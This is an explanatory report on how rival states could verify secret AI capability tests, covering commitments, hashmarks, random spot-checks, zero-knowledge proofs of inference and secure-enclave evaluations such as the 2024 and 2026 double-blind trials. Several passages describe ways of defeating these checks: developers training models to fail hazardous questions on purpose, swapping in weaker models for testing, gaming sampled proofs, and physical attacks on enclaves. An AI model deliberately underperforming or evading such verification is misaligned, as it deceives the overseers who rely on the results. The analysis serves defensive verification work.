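Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* (2014) explains the idea with two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has two cups of marbles and wants to prove that they hold the same number without telling Bob what it is. She prepares two buckets, each holding 100 marbles minus the secret number. Bob decides which cup she empties into which bucket. If both buckets end up with 100 marbles, he has evidence that the cups matched but doesn't know how many marbles were in them. If the cups differ and Alice has adjusted the buckets to hide this,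 Bob has an even chance of choosing the pairing that exposes the mismatch.

In warhead inspections, bubble detectors serve as the buckets. These are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when fast neutrons pass through. The detectors have no electronics that anyone could hack. They also keep the bubbles from earlier exposures, so the owner can "preload" a detector by exposing it to neutrons before the inspection.

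Suppose the two sides agree that a detector would collect 1,000 bubbles if nothing stood between it and the neutron source. Glaser, Barak and Goldston used this total in their simulation in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*. The other numbers here are invented. The owner knows that a true warhead lets through enough neutrons to add 340 bubbles at one position, so he secretly preloads the detector there with 660. After the measurement, the inspector counts about 1,000 bubbles, as she expected before she started, so she learns nothing about the 340.

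If the owner has altered the warhead so that it blocks more neutrons and adds only 250 bubbles, the detector will show about 910 bubbles instead of the average of 1,000 for a true warhead. The standard deviation of a random count like this is the square root of its average, or about 32 for an average of 1,000. The reading is therefore nearly three standard deviations low. A true warhead would produce a reading that low or lower about once in 450 measurements.

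One low reading is not enough to accuse anyone, because with the simulation's 367 detectors, even a true warhead would produce about one reading that low by chance. The inspector has to look at the whole set of detectors or repeat the measurement. After nine measurements at the same position, the altered warhead's total would be about 8,190 instead of 9,000, which is 8.5 standard deviations low.

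The owner could try to hide the alteration by preloading the detector with 750. But he has to offer the detectors in pairs, and the inspector decides which one to use on the reference warhead and which on the object she is checking. If he preloads one with 660 and the other with 750, there is an even chance that she will use each on the warhead he meant for the other. The altered warhead will then read 910 and the true one 1,090. If he preloads both with 750, the true warhead will always read 1,090. He has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing her choice correctly ten times in a row.

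In their simulation, Glaser and colleagues replaced the tungsten rings in a non-nuclear test object with lead, which made the readings too high instead of too low. They set the test to wrongly reject 5% of genuine objects. With 60 to 65 detectors, it then missed fewer than 1% of the fakes.

### From simulation to experiment

In 2016, researchers at Princeton tried the method with real neutrons. They arranged five-centimetre cubes of aluminium and steel under a hood and used seven detectors with an agreed total of about 1,200 bubbles. An arrangement identical to the reference gave readings close to that total in every detector. Three of the four fakes were obvious: a mirror image, an arrangement with an extra steel cube, and one with a steel cube missing. The fourth, which had aluminium in place of a single steel cube, gave only moderately suspicious readings. A genuine object would produce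 readings at least that odd about 1.3% of the time, so an inspector would probably want to repeat the test.

The experiment showed that the preloading works, but it used metal cubes, which are very different from a warhead. Princeton University (2016) listed remaining problems, including how to confirm that the reference warhead is real, how to give the inspector confidence in preloads she cannot see, and whether the neutron source is safe to use on real weapons.

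Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed the idea in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* in 2015. They thought a reference warhead was unavoidable. Without one, the inspector could establish that all the owner's objects were identical, but they might all be empty containers.

They also worried about accidents. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the detector in the example would read 660, and the inspector could subtract this from 1,000 to get the secret 340. Misaligning the warhead slightly would reveal less, but the leaked information could add up over many inspections. The natural way to check that the equipment works is to see it reject a fake, but the inspector can't ask for this because a failed test reveals part of the preload. Marleau and colleagues suggested removing the detectors and mixing them up before anyone counts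 the bubbles, though they were not sure this would hide everything.

The same leak deters a dishonest owner, who risks his secrets by cheating. An honest owner might also lose his secrets through bad luck, so he would have to decide whether the inspection was worth that risk.

### What an AI test can borrow

Suppose Britain runs its secret yeast test on a British model and wants China to accept the result. The questions and the model are both secret, and Britain owns both. Most parts of a warhead inspection then have a rough equivalent in the AI test.

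| Warhead inspection | AI test |
|---|---|
| Warhead | The model's weights |
| Radiation measurement | The model's answers to the secret questions |
| Attribute check | Does the model score below 60%? |
| Template check | Is this the model that Britain tested in March? |
| Information barrier | A computer that marks the answers and shows only the verdict |
| Preload | Secret numbers added to the model's marks |
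| Inspector's choice of detector | Evaluator's choice of test computer, questions and copy of the model |
| Seal on the container | A digital fingerprint of the model's files |

The inspector's last-minute choice is the easiest part to borrow. Marleau and colleagues thought it was one of the most valuable parts of the proposal, and it does not depend on the type of detector. A Chinese evaluator could choose one of ten identical test computers and take the other nine apart, or choose which batch of unseen questions the model has to answer.

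Preloading is also possible, at least in principle. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) suggested that a similar technique could compare other kinds of confidential data. For example, preloading could hide the yeast model's scores by topic (72 for feeding the yeast, 51 for keeping it alive and 9 for drying it).

If the developer then made a small update, Britain could add 28, 49 and 91 to the new scores to show that the model's abilities had not changed. Each total should be close to 100. If the update had taught the model to answer 40 questions about drying, the last total would be 131. The evaluator would have to choose at random which set of secret numbers went with which model, just as the inspector chooses between detectors.

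But a computer would have to mark the answers and add the numbers, and the evaluator would have to trust it. Bubble detectors were attractive because they avoided that problem. Preloading could still hide the topic scores, but it would not remove the need for an information barrier.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A warhead inspector wants proof that something is present, but an AI evaluator usually wants proof that an ability is absent. Proving that an ability is absent is harder, because a developer can train a model to fail, while a warhead's owner can at most shield its plutonium. The inspectors in the 2009 exercise had to search for hidden material with both gamma and neutron monitors, because shielding against both is harder, and they found the work very time-consuming. AI evaluators would similarly have to try several ways of getting the model to perform at its best.

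There is also no agreed dangerous model to compare others against, as inspectors do with a reference warhead. Warheads of the same type are nearly identical by design, but two models that are equally good at teaching people to grow yeast may have completely different weights. A template check can therefore show that a model is the one Britain has already tested, but not that an unfamiliar model is safe.

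Models are also much easier to copy than warheads. A seal on a container is useful because the warhead inside cannot be anywhere else, but a company could submit a weak version of its model and give its customers a stronger one. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say that one of the main difficulties in evaluating another country's AI is making sure the correct model is tested. They suggest using secure enclaves to help check that the tested weights and code match those in use. An evaluator could also choose a server that was answering customers' questions and check the fingerprint of the model on it. Neither method would find a copy in an undeclared data centre.

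The hardest problem is judging the questions. Both sides of a nuclear treaty know how plutonium behaves, and they can test a detector on standard samples. In an AI test, the questions are part of the measuring equipment, so a barrier that hides them also hides their faults. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that even a reliably verified score does not show that the test addresses the danger that worries governments. Public models with known scores could serve as standard samples and show that the equipment gives consistent results, but not that the questions measure an ability to grow yeast.

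A Chinese biologist could check a random sample of the yeast questions, but none of the croissant questions. In the croissant test, she might be convinced that the light was green for the right model, and a cryptographic commitment might help convince her that nobody had changed the questions afterwards. But she would still have to trust Britain that the questions were good.

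## Proving that a hidden test was fixed and fairly scored

Suppose Britain announces that a British model scored 59% on a secret yeast test with a pass mark of 60%. Chinese officials will wonder whether Britain moved the pass mark, or dropped some questions after seeing the model's answers. Cryptography can settle doubts like these without revealing the whole test, and most methods start with a hash function.

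### Fingerprints and commitments

A hash function is a public program that turns a text of any length into a short string of characters, which can serve as a fingerprint of the text. The same text always gives the same string, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string or to find two texts with the same string.

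Suppose Britain wants to keep the pass mark secret until after the test and then prove that it was 60% all along. Before the test, it should add a long random string to the text "60%", hash the two together and publish the fingerprint. Without the random string, anyone could hash "1%", "2%" and so on, and find the match on the sixtieth attempt. After the test, Britain reveals the text and the random string, and anyone can hash them and compare the result with the published fingerprint. This method, called a commitment, keeps the text secret until Britain reveals it and prevents Britain from swapping it for another text.

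A commitment proves that a text has not changed since a certain date, but it doesn't show how the author chose the text. Britain could write ten yeast tests, commit to and run them all, and then open only the one with the most convenient result. A model that would get 62% of all possible yeast questions right has about a 19% chance of scoring 60% or less on a random 500 of them. If Britain can choose from ten such tests, the chance that at least one gives a score that low is nearly 90%. The parties should therefore allow only one registered commitment for each test.

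Britain could also try questions on its own model and keep the ones the model gets wrong. China cannot see when British testers first got access to the model, so the safest rule is to register the commitment before the developer finishes training the model.

### Hashmarks

Bricman uses hashes so that developers can mark their own models without seeing the answer key. The method has six steps.

1. Several experts write questions with short, exact answers.
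2. Each expert hashes the answers with a deliberately slow hash function. The expert adds the question to the answer before hashing, so the same answer to two questions has two different fingerprints.
3. An auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions, without the answers. The experts answer the ones they can and hash those answers in the same way.
4. The auditor discards any question that too few experts answered, or on which their fingerprints disagree. This doesn't require the auditor to read a single answer.
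5. The auditor publishes the remaining questions in plain text, with the fingerprints of the answers.
6. A developer asks the model a question, hashes its answer and compares the two fingerprints. If they match, the model was right.

The weakness is that an attacker can hash possible answers until one matches a fingerprint. A slow hash function only makes each guess take longer. Bricman suggests settings that allow about one guess a minute on one core of an ordinary processor. Each guess also uses a lot of memory, which makes specialised chips less useful. The table gives the time to try every possible answer at one guess a second, and at Bricman's rate for an attacker with 10,000 cores.

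| Possible answers | One guess a second | One guess a minute on 10,000 cores |
|---|---|---|
| 300 (oven temperatures) | 5 minutes | 1 minute |
| A million | About 12 days | Under 2 hours |
| A million million | About 32,000 years | About 190 years |

A slow hash can protect an obscure answer from an amateur, but an intelligence service would quickly find the answer if there were only a million possibilities. Hashing the question together with each answer forces the attacker to start again for every question, which helps a little.

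A language model can also put the most likely guesses first. Suppose a model gives the right answer once in every 100 attempts. An amateur baker could not normally tell which attempt was right, but he could use the published fingerprint to check 100 attempts in under two hours, with a 63% chance of finding the right answer. Bricman acknowledges that confirming a guess this way would be of some value to an attacker, but argues that a model that finds the answer in a few attempts already had part of the knowledge. That is true, but the amateur could not have used that knowledge without the fingerprint.

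The answers also have to be exact, because "25 °C" and "25 degrees" have unrelated fingerprints. The name of a chemical works well as an answer, but a diagnosis of why a batch of croissants failed does not, because two experts would word it differently.

The questions are public and may be hazardous. Bricman cites an article about files from an al-Qaeda computer, which reports that the group became interested in biological weapons only after its enemies repeatedly said such weapons were easy to make. He suggests mixing in less sensitive questions to distract attackers, but this makes the score less informative. If only one question in ten is about a serious danger, a model could score 90% while missing all the questions about serious dangers, or 10% while getting them all right.

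Finally, a developer can train a model to fail public questions, or lie about the score. Hashmarks would suit a government that wants to check its own companies' models in private, but they give other governments no reason to believe the result.

### Opening questions at random

A better way to convince another state is to keep the questions secret, commit to them, and let the other side check a random sample. Britain could test its model on 500 yeast questions like this:

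1. Britain shuffles the questions and numbers them. It publishes a separate commitment for each one, covering the question, its answer key and its grading guide, and announces the pass mark.
2. It runs the test. It then publishes the total score and a commitment to the model's reply and mark for each question.
3. China picks 30 numbers at random.
4. Britain opens those 30. A Chinese biologist checks that each text matches its fingerprint, and then judges whether the question is sound and the mark is fair.
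5. Britain retires the 30 questions, since Chinese developers could now train on them, and commits to replacements before the next test.

Britain can also combine the 500 fingerprints into one by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on. To open a question, it would reveal the question, its random string and nine other fingerprints, which together are enough to recompute the combined one.

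If a fraction *f* of the questions is bad, one random pick misses the bad ones with probability 1 − *f*. The chance that *k* picks all miss them is (1 − *f*)^*k*. With 10% bad and 30 opened, this is 0.9 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 4%. (The exact figure for 500 questions is 3.8%, because nobody opens the same question twice.)

| Share of questions that are bad | Missed with 10 opened | Missed with 30 opened | Missed with 100 opened |
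|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 3% | 74% | 40% | 5% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% | Less than 0.01% |

Opening questions at random is a good way to expose a shoddy test, but it often misses a small fraud. Suppose the model really answered 310 questions correctly (62%), and Britain marked 15 of those answers wrong to report 295 (59%). Only 3% of the marks would be false, so a random check of 30 questions would miss them all 40% of the time. China should therefore be allowed to open more questions the closer the score is to the pass mark.

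China should not treat every bad question as cheating. If honest authors get 2% of their questions wrong, a check of 30 questions will find at least one mistake about 45% of the time. If the parties tolerate two mistakes and reject the test at three, they would wrongly reject an honest test only about 2% of the time, but they would accept a test with 10% bad questions about 41% of the time. They could reduce both errors by opening more questions, if Britain can safely reveal them.

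### What each check gives away

Ten tests with 30 openings each would show China 300 real questions, and Britain would have to write 300 replacements. A random sample also reveals what the whole test covers. If 30% of the questions concern drying, China will probably see about nine of those in its first 30, and after 300 it will know the share to within about five percentage points. It could then infer which step worries British intelligence.

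Britain can limit the damage by making separate commitments to the question, the answer key, the model's reply and the mark. It could then open all four commitments for the biologist but only those to the marks for a statistician.

Opening randomly chosen questions would not avoid the secrecy law that covers an American test about the croissant. Retiring a question does not declassify it, so a Chinese evaluator would still need an agreement under section 144(d) to read even one.

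### Proving which model answered

The biologist in the yeast test can check 30 replies against the grading guide but cannot tell whether they came from the right model. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced a particular reply without revealing the model's weights. This proof needs only software, unlike the warhead version, which uses bubble detectors.

The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights. When the model answers a question, a program called a prover rewrites the calculation as a long list of whole-number steps and commits to all the intermediate results. A hash of that commitment then determines a set of random mathematical checks, so the developer cannot know the checks when it commits. If any step was wrong, the checks will almost certainly fail. Anyone who has the question, the reply and the commitment to the weights can verify the proof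 on an ordinary computer.

Published systems now cover a wide range of model sizes. The figures below come from *Jolt Atlas* (2026); *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which timed the older system zkLLM; Solberg's *Sable* (2026); and Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

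| System | Parameters in the model | Reported proving time |
|---|---|---|
| Jolt Atlas | 250,000 | 14 seconds on a laptop |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one graphics processor |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, of which about 17 billion work on each token | About 110 tokens a second on one graphics processor |

Anthropic published FlashProve on 2 November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove that 1,000 tokens came from a 400-billion-parameter model. FlashProve needs roughly 72 to 94 times as much processor time as ordinary software uses on the same text, which would be too expensive for a public chatbot.

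FlashProve would be practical for a test. If each of the 500 yeast questions, with its reply, filled FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens, one processor could prove all 512,000 tokens in about 78 minutes, after 39 minutes of preparation. China would receive about 9.4 gigabytes of proofs and need less than two and a half hours to check them, or less than ten minutes if it checked only the 30 opened questions.

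The limit of 1,024 tokens is a bigger problem than the cost. It is enough for a 300-word answer, but many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and a hacking test can last hours. Sable can handle 16,384 tokens, but it does not hide the weights. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal them completely.

The proofs also apply to a slightly different model. Ordinary servers use rounded decimal arithmetic, and the results can depend on the order of the calculations. A proof needs exact steps, so both systems convert the model to whole numbers. In Solberg's main test, the converted model chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Two other converted models scored up to 1.7 percentage points lower on standard tests, which could make a model close to the pass mark fail. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is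 Actually Answering You* reports that in FlashProve's tests, none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's preferred tokens all the way through. Britain would therefore have to run the test on the whole-number version, and China would have to accept it as a fair substitute for the version that customers use.

### What a proof leaves visible

FlashProve hides the weights, but the person who checks the proof has to see the question and the reply. Infobae adds that FlashProve doesn't hide the model's architecture, and that the time it takes to produce a proof might reveal something about the weights. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default, and even when it checks a whole reply, a shortened reply still passes. A developer could use this to remove the dangerous end of an answer about yeast.

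A more ambitious proof could hide the test as well. It would show that the committed model, given the committed questions, produced replies that matched the committed answer key 295 times out of 500. China would learn only the score. Bricman raised this possibility in 2023 and thought the tools were still immature. It would work best with multiple-choice questions, because for free-text answers the proof would have to include the marking. Whoever produces the proof needs both the questions and the weights. The British government might have both for a British model. If the model were Chinese, neither government would have both, so the usual suggestion is a sealed computer whose hardware attests to what it is running.

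Proving only parts of the calculation would be cheaper. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, proposes checking random pieces of an ordinary model's run, without converting the model to whole numbers and without revealing hidden instructions. If a share σ of the calculation is wrong, *k* checks catch it with probability 1 − (1 − σ)^*k*, which is the same formula as for bad questions. But a hash picks the pieces, so a cheat can privately start again until the selection happens to be lucky. Song allows for about 18 billion billion attempts, and therefore needs 315 checks even to catch a run that is half wrong. (In the yeast test China picks the questions itself, and Britain gets only one attempt.)

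At Song's default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song designed the system to catch companies that secretly use a cheaper model, and the tolerance may be acceptable for that purpose. But it is much too loose for a weapons test, where changing one number can make a correct answer wrong.

Even an exact proof shows only that the model gave a particular reply. If a developer trains a model to fail questions about yeast, its wrong answers will still have valid proofs.

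### Whether the questions measure the danger

Proving that a hidden test was fixed in advance and fairly scored does not show that it measures the right capability. For example, Britain could commit to 500 questions about the history of the croissant, with a correct answer key, fair marking and valid proofs. A model's score of 12% on that test would not show whether the model can teach an amateur to bake.

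A biologist who opened 30 questions from a test that bad would notice the problem at once. She would have more trouble judging a yeast test whose questions are all sound but never mention drying. She can tell from a random sample that questions about drying are rare, since she would probably have seen at least one if they made up 10% of the test. Whether their absence matters depends on whether amateurs fail at drying, which she may not know, and the British will not tell her if they know it from an informant.

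Scher and Thiergart expect that many important properties of AI systems may remain impossible to verify even if engineers solve security and model identification, because the science of evaluation is still young. The laboratory trial with 153 beginners illustrates the difficulty. A commitment to the virology test used to choose the trial's models would have proved that nobody had altered the questions, but researchers needed eight weeks in a laboratory to find out how little they could infer about beginners from the scores.

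## Running a secret test on a secret model in a sealed computer

Britain may be able to get a British model's weights for its yeast test, but a Chinese company will not send its weights to London, and Britain will not send its questions to Beijing. The two sides could instead send the weights and questions to a computer that neither can look inside. It would run the test, report the score and delete everything else.

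A sealed computer depends on a secure enclave, an area of a processor with encrypted memory that the machine's operator cannot read. The enclave provides attestation, a statement signed by the hardware of exactly which software the enclave is running. Cloud companies already rent machines like this to customers who do not want the companies' staff to see their data.

### From the chip upwards

Trask and colleagues, who tried double-blind evaluation on one of Google's models, trace the protection to secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key, which it uses to sign statements, and a public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for each public key. A valid signature therefore comes from a genuine chip, unless someone has extracted the secret numbers or the manufacturer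 has mishandled its certification keys.

Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key to encrypt the enclave's memory, and it destroys the key when the enclave stops. An operator who inspected the memory would see only scrambled data. Large AI models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection must cover them too. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the main processor and the GPU encrypt the link between them, and GPUs in the same machine also encrypt the links they share.

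Encryption doesn't protect secrets if the software inside the enclave sends them out. Many data centres manage their machines with a program called Kubernetes. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) warn in *ENCLAVEX* that, without extra precautions, a Kubernetes administrator can open a session inside a protected machine and read its data. An enclave for secret tests therefore needs an operating system with no screen, keyboard or remote login, and programs that cannot freely send messages.

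To show which software is running, each layer uses a hash function to take a fingerprint of the next layer before starting it. The chip then signs the set of fingerprints. But a fingerprint is useful only if people know which program it belongs to. The programmers therefore publish the source code in a form that always produces the same file, which is called a reproducible build. Anyone can then build the program and compare fingerprints, so a single honest person who gets a different result can expose a substitution.

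Each party runs its own check before it sends any data. It gives the enclave a new random number that must appear in the signed report, so that nobody can reuse an old report. It then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprints with the ones it expects. The report also includes a public key that the enclave has just created, which lets the party set up an encrypted connection that ends inside that enclave. The automatic part of the check took about 1.2 seconds in Schambach and colleagues' measurements, but people need much longer to read the source code.

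Both parties still have to trust the manufacturer, because the code built into the chip is secret and nobody else can rebuild it. Trask and colleagues point out that this code is the same for every customer, so a cloud company cannot use it to target one of them. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one manufacturer's version of the technology, adds that attestation shows which code the machine loaded, but not that the code is correct. The chip will still sign the attestation if Britain's marking program gives points for the wrong temperature.

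### Putting two secrets in one machine

An enclave protects one customer from the cloud company. Two customers who distrust each other can also use it, if they first agree on the program. The textbook case is the Millionaires' Problem, in which two people want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that compares two numbers, names the richer person and deletes the numbers. Each person checks that the enclave is running that program, and then sends their balance.

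AI tests are harder because the code itself may be secret, in which case each side would have to approve code it cannot read. A developer may not want to reveal its inference code, which uses the weights to produce replies, and an evaluator's marking code could show which answers the evaluator considers dangerous.

Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code but limit what those parts can do. Any AI program consists of small standard operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, and most of these are public. The parties agree on a list of operations that only calculate and never send data out of the enclave. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only operations on the list.

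The complete procedure has seven steps. The non-profit OpenMined wrote the software that coordinates them, PySyft.

1. The developer prepares the weights and inference code, the evaluator prepares the questions and marking code, and they agree to go ahead.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. The only extra power this gives them is the ability to switch it off.
3. Each asks the enclave for a signed fingerprint of its software and checks it.
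4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each can upload a fake model or fake questions for the other to practise on.
5. Each uploads its real code, with parts blacked out if necessary, and its real model or questions.
6. Each reads the other's code, sees confirmation that the hidden parts use only approved operations, and gives or refuses its approval.
7. If both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to one or both of them, as they agreed beforehand.

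Step 6 gives the developer a veto. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) notes that model owners could refuse any question in the projects that had used OpenMined's software. It suggests that legislation may have to force companies to accept important research. An agreement between states would need a similar obligation, or a developer could reject any test it expected to go badly.

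### The 2024 trial

Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), Anthropic and OpenMined tried an early version of this procedure in 2024. Both sides used public material instead of real secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old model, and the institute supplied five rows from CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU, and services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestation.

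*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. The computer took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that to load the model and data, run the test and deliver the results. People spent the rest preparing and approving the code.

The trial showed that a government institute and a company could jointly control a test, but the protection was incomplete even by design. Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code, though not its data, and the outside researcher could see the design of the model. OpenMined later acknowledged in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial had not reached the main goal of having two organisations protect real secrets this way.

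### The 2026 trials

Two trials with real secrets followed, and Google DeepMind announced them on 27 August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes them as the first double-blind evaluations of a proprietary "frontier class" model. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models.

| | AVERI's trial | Singapore's trial |
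|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | AVERI, a non-profit that audits AI | Singapore's AI Safety Institute |
| Source of the prompts | MLCommons, an AI benchmarking group | The institute |
| Subjects | Weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime | Harmful content in Singapore's context |
| Published scores | None | None |

The MLCommons prompts came from the reserve set of the AILuminate benchmark, and no model had processed them before. The weapons prompts covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards. For AVERI's trial, the enclave ran on Google's cloud, with an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100. Google could not see the prompts or the replies, and the evaluators could not see the weights.

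The trials are good evidence that a large developer's lawyers and engineers will let a valuable model into an enclave with somebody else's secret questions, but they are not evidence about weapons capability. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* states that AILuminate classifies each reply as violating its guidelines or not. AILuminate therefore tests whether a model behaves safely, and a model that can explain how to grow the yeast but refuses would do well. Trask and colleagues also do not report scores, so outsiders cannot compare the results with those of an ordinary test on the same model.

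Trask and colleagues say protection adds less than 5% to the computing needed, but they cite NVIDIA for this figure and did not measure it in the trials. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* claims up to 98% of normal performance on its newer chips. Schambach and colleagues found a much larger slowdown when they ran a small model on an NVIDIA H200. Protection reduced the amount of text the model produced per second by 35% to 63%, with the smallest loss when the machine handled many requests at once. The main cause was the extra encrypting and copying of data on its way to and from the GPU.

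Even the worst of these slowdowns is tolerable for a weapons test. A run that normally takes an hour would take about 2 hours and 40 minutes. The same slowdown would be a bigger problem for a company that wanted to serve all its customers from enclaves.

### What the evaluators had to take on trust

The trials fell short of the full design, as Trask and colleagues acknowledge. Gemini relied on some of Google's own code, and replacing it with public operations would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code or confirm that the hidden parts used only approved operations. Google told AVERI about this limitation, and AVERI accepted it.

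The operating system was open source, and outsiders had validated its build process, but they could not reproduce individual builds because each one requires private signing keys. Google also owned the model and ran the data centre, and its own services signed and verified the attestation report confirming that the machine was genuine.

That was probably acceptable to AVERI, because Google had little to gain from stealing a few prompts and a lot to lose if anyone found out. A Chinese official would not accept the same arrangement from a British company testing its own model in its own data centre. Google could make the arrangement more independent without new scientific discoveries by publishing more code and letting others verify the reports. It is less certain how much of this a company would do for its most valuable model.

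Model size is another limit. If each parameter takes one byte, a trillion-parameter model needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, or at least 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. NVIDIA says its newer machines can protect up to eight GPUs working together, and those GPUs have more memory. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to clusters of many machines. In 2024, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned that the timing of messages between GPUs in a large cluster could reveal details of the model.

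The main bottleneck was the work of lawyers negotiating agreements and engineers reviewing code, which took far more effort than the computing. Two rival governments would probably take longer, because each would want to read every line of code and would distrust the other's reasons for withholding any of it.

On 27 March 2026 the American centre CAISI also announced a research agreement with OpenMined to develop ways of testing AI systems while keeping the data, models or benchmarks confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) lists "national security considerations" among the reasons for confidentiality, but it does not mention classified questions. Its examples of what to measure are less sensitive, such as whether AI makes workers more productive.

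### Who makes the chip and who guards it

Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is safe as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer do not collude. That assumption is reasonable for a bank that rents a computer. Between states, one side's government may control both the chip and the building, and it can order companies to cooperate.

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American companies. If the US government obtained a manufacturer's certification keys, it could make an ordinary computer pass as a sealed one. A Chinese developer that sent its weights there would get a valid attestation report while American officials copied the model. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the developer could not rule it out by checking the report. Using a Chinese chip instead would give the American side the same worry.

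The host has a different advantage, which is physical access to the machine. According to *Proof of Cloud* (2025), researchers have published practical physical attacks that defeat current enclaves, some using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Intel and AMD both say their products do not protect against such active physical attacks. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that on one older generation of AMD processors, software alone was enough to extract the chip's root secret. Someone who steals a chip's keys can also forge its reports. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) notes that a valid signature cannot show whether someone has already stolen the signing key.

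*TEE Anchor* (2026) makes the common argument that machines in closely guarded data centres are harder to attack physically. *Proof of Cloud* proposes a way to confirm that an enclave is in such a data centre, since ordinary attestation does not reveal the machine's location. This helps a company that trusts its cloud provider's guards, but it would not help China if the guards worked for the British government.

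The table shows who could cheat if Britain's yeast questions met a Chinese company's model.

| Host | Maker of the chip | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | An American company | British engineers attack the machine and copy the weights, perhaps with American help |
| China | An American company | Chinese engineers attack the machine, read the questions and forge a low score |
| A neutral country, with guards from both sides | An American company | The American government gets the manufacturer to help Britain |
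| A neutral country, with guards from both sides | An American company for one machine, a Chinese company for another | Either manufacturer leaks the secrets, but a false score would require both |

Running the test on two machines with different chips would make the score more trustworthy, because the results should be nearly the same and a large difference would be suspicious. But it would also make the questions and the weights less safe, because each machine would hold both. The parties would have to decide whether they were more worried about a false score or a leak.

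A neutral building with joint guards seems the best choice for the yeast test. Picking one machine at random and taking the others apart, as in a warhead inspection, could expose a machine the host had altered, but not a weakness the manufacturer had put in every chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes special hardware that would show both sides only the result of an evaluation. The two sides would still need to agree on who makes the hardware.

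### Classified questions

Beers and Toner suggest that enclaves could let governments use questions that are secret for national security reasons. Isaac and colleagues also mention government bodies as possible users. But none of the three trials used classified material, and no government appears to have said publicly that it would allow such material on a machine outside its control.

A security official would understandably refuse to send nuclear questions to a building that foreigners can enter, for use on a chip whose manufacturer does not promise that it can resist a physical attack. Encrypting the questions on the way would not satisfy her, because the enclave has to decrypt them to use them. A leak of the questions could not be undone, whereas a company that lost its weights could at least train a new model eventually.

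An official is more likely to approve an enclave inside her own government's secure facility. The questions would then be as safe as they are now, and the enclave would protect the developer's weights from the government. This would address the worry that an agency might secretly keep a copy of a model it had tested. Help Net Security describes Weight Custody Manifest, a new standard from the company OPAQUE that could help. The receiving machine gets the key to decrypt the weights only after it proves that it meets the developer's conditions. OPAQUE has released the standard as a preview for developers.

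The developer would still have to check an attestation report from a facility with no internet connection, so officials would have to release the report or admit a cleared company employee. Because the government would control the building, it could also attack the machine. The enclave would be a useful protection on top of a contract between an American company and the American government, but a Chinese company would have no reason to rely on it.

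### How much a score gives away

Even a perfect enclave has to release a result, and a dishonest party can hide information in it. The maximum amount, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible results, so a result with two possible values can carry one bit and a result with four can carry two. A score on 200 yeast questions can take 201 values, from 0 to 200, so it can carry at most about 7.7 bits.

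| What leaves the enclave | Possible results | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 bit |
| Below, too close to call, or above | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| Total score | 201 | 7.7 bits |
| Total score and number of refusals | 20,301 | 14.3 bits |
| Separate scores on 80, 60 and 60 questions | 301,401 | 18.2 bits |
| Right or wrong for every question | 2 multiplied by itself 200 times | 200 bits |
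| All the replies, at 400 tokens each | Too many to write out | About 1.3 million bits |

(The last row assumes that the model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000.)

An evaluator could not feasibly smuggle out a model's weights through its test scores. A model with 400 billion eight-bit parameters contains 3.2 trillion bits, so hiding part of the model in the total score from each run would take more than 400 billion runs.

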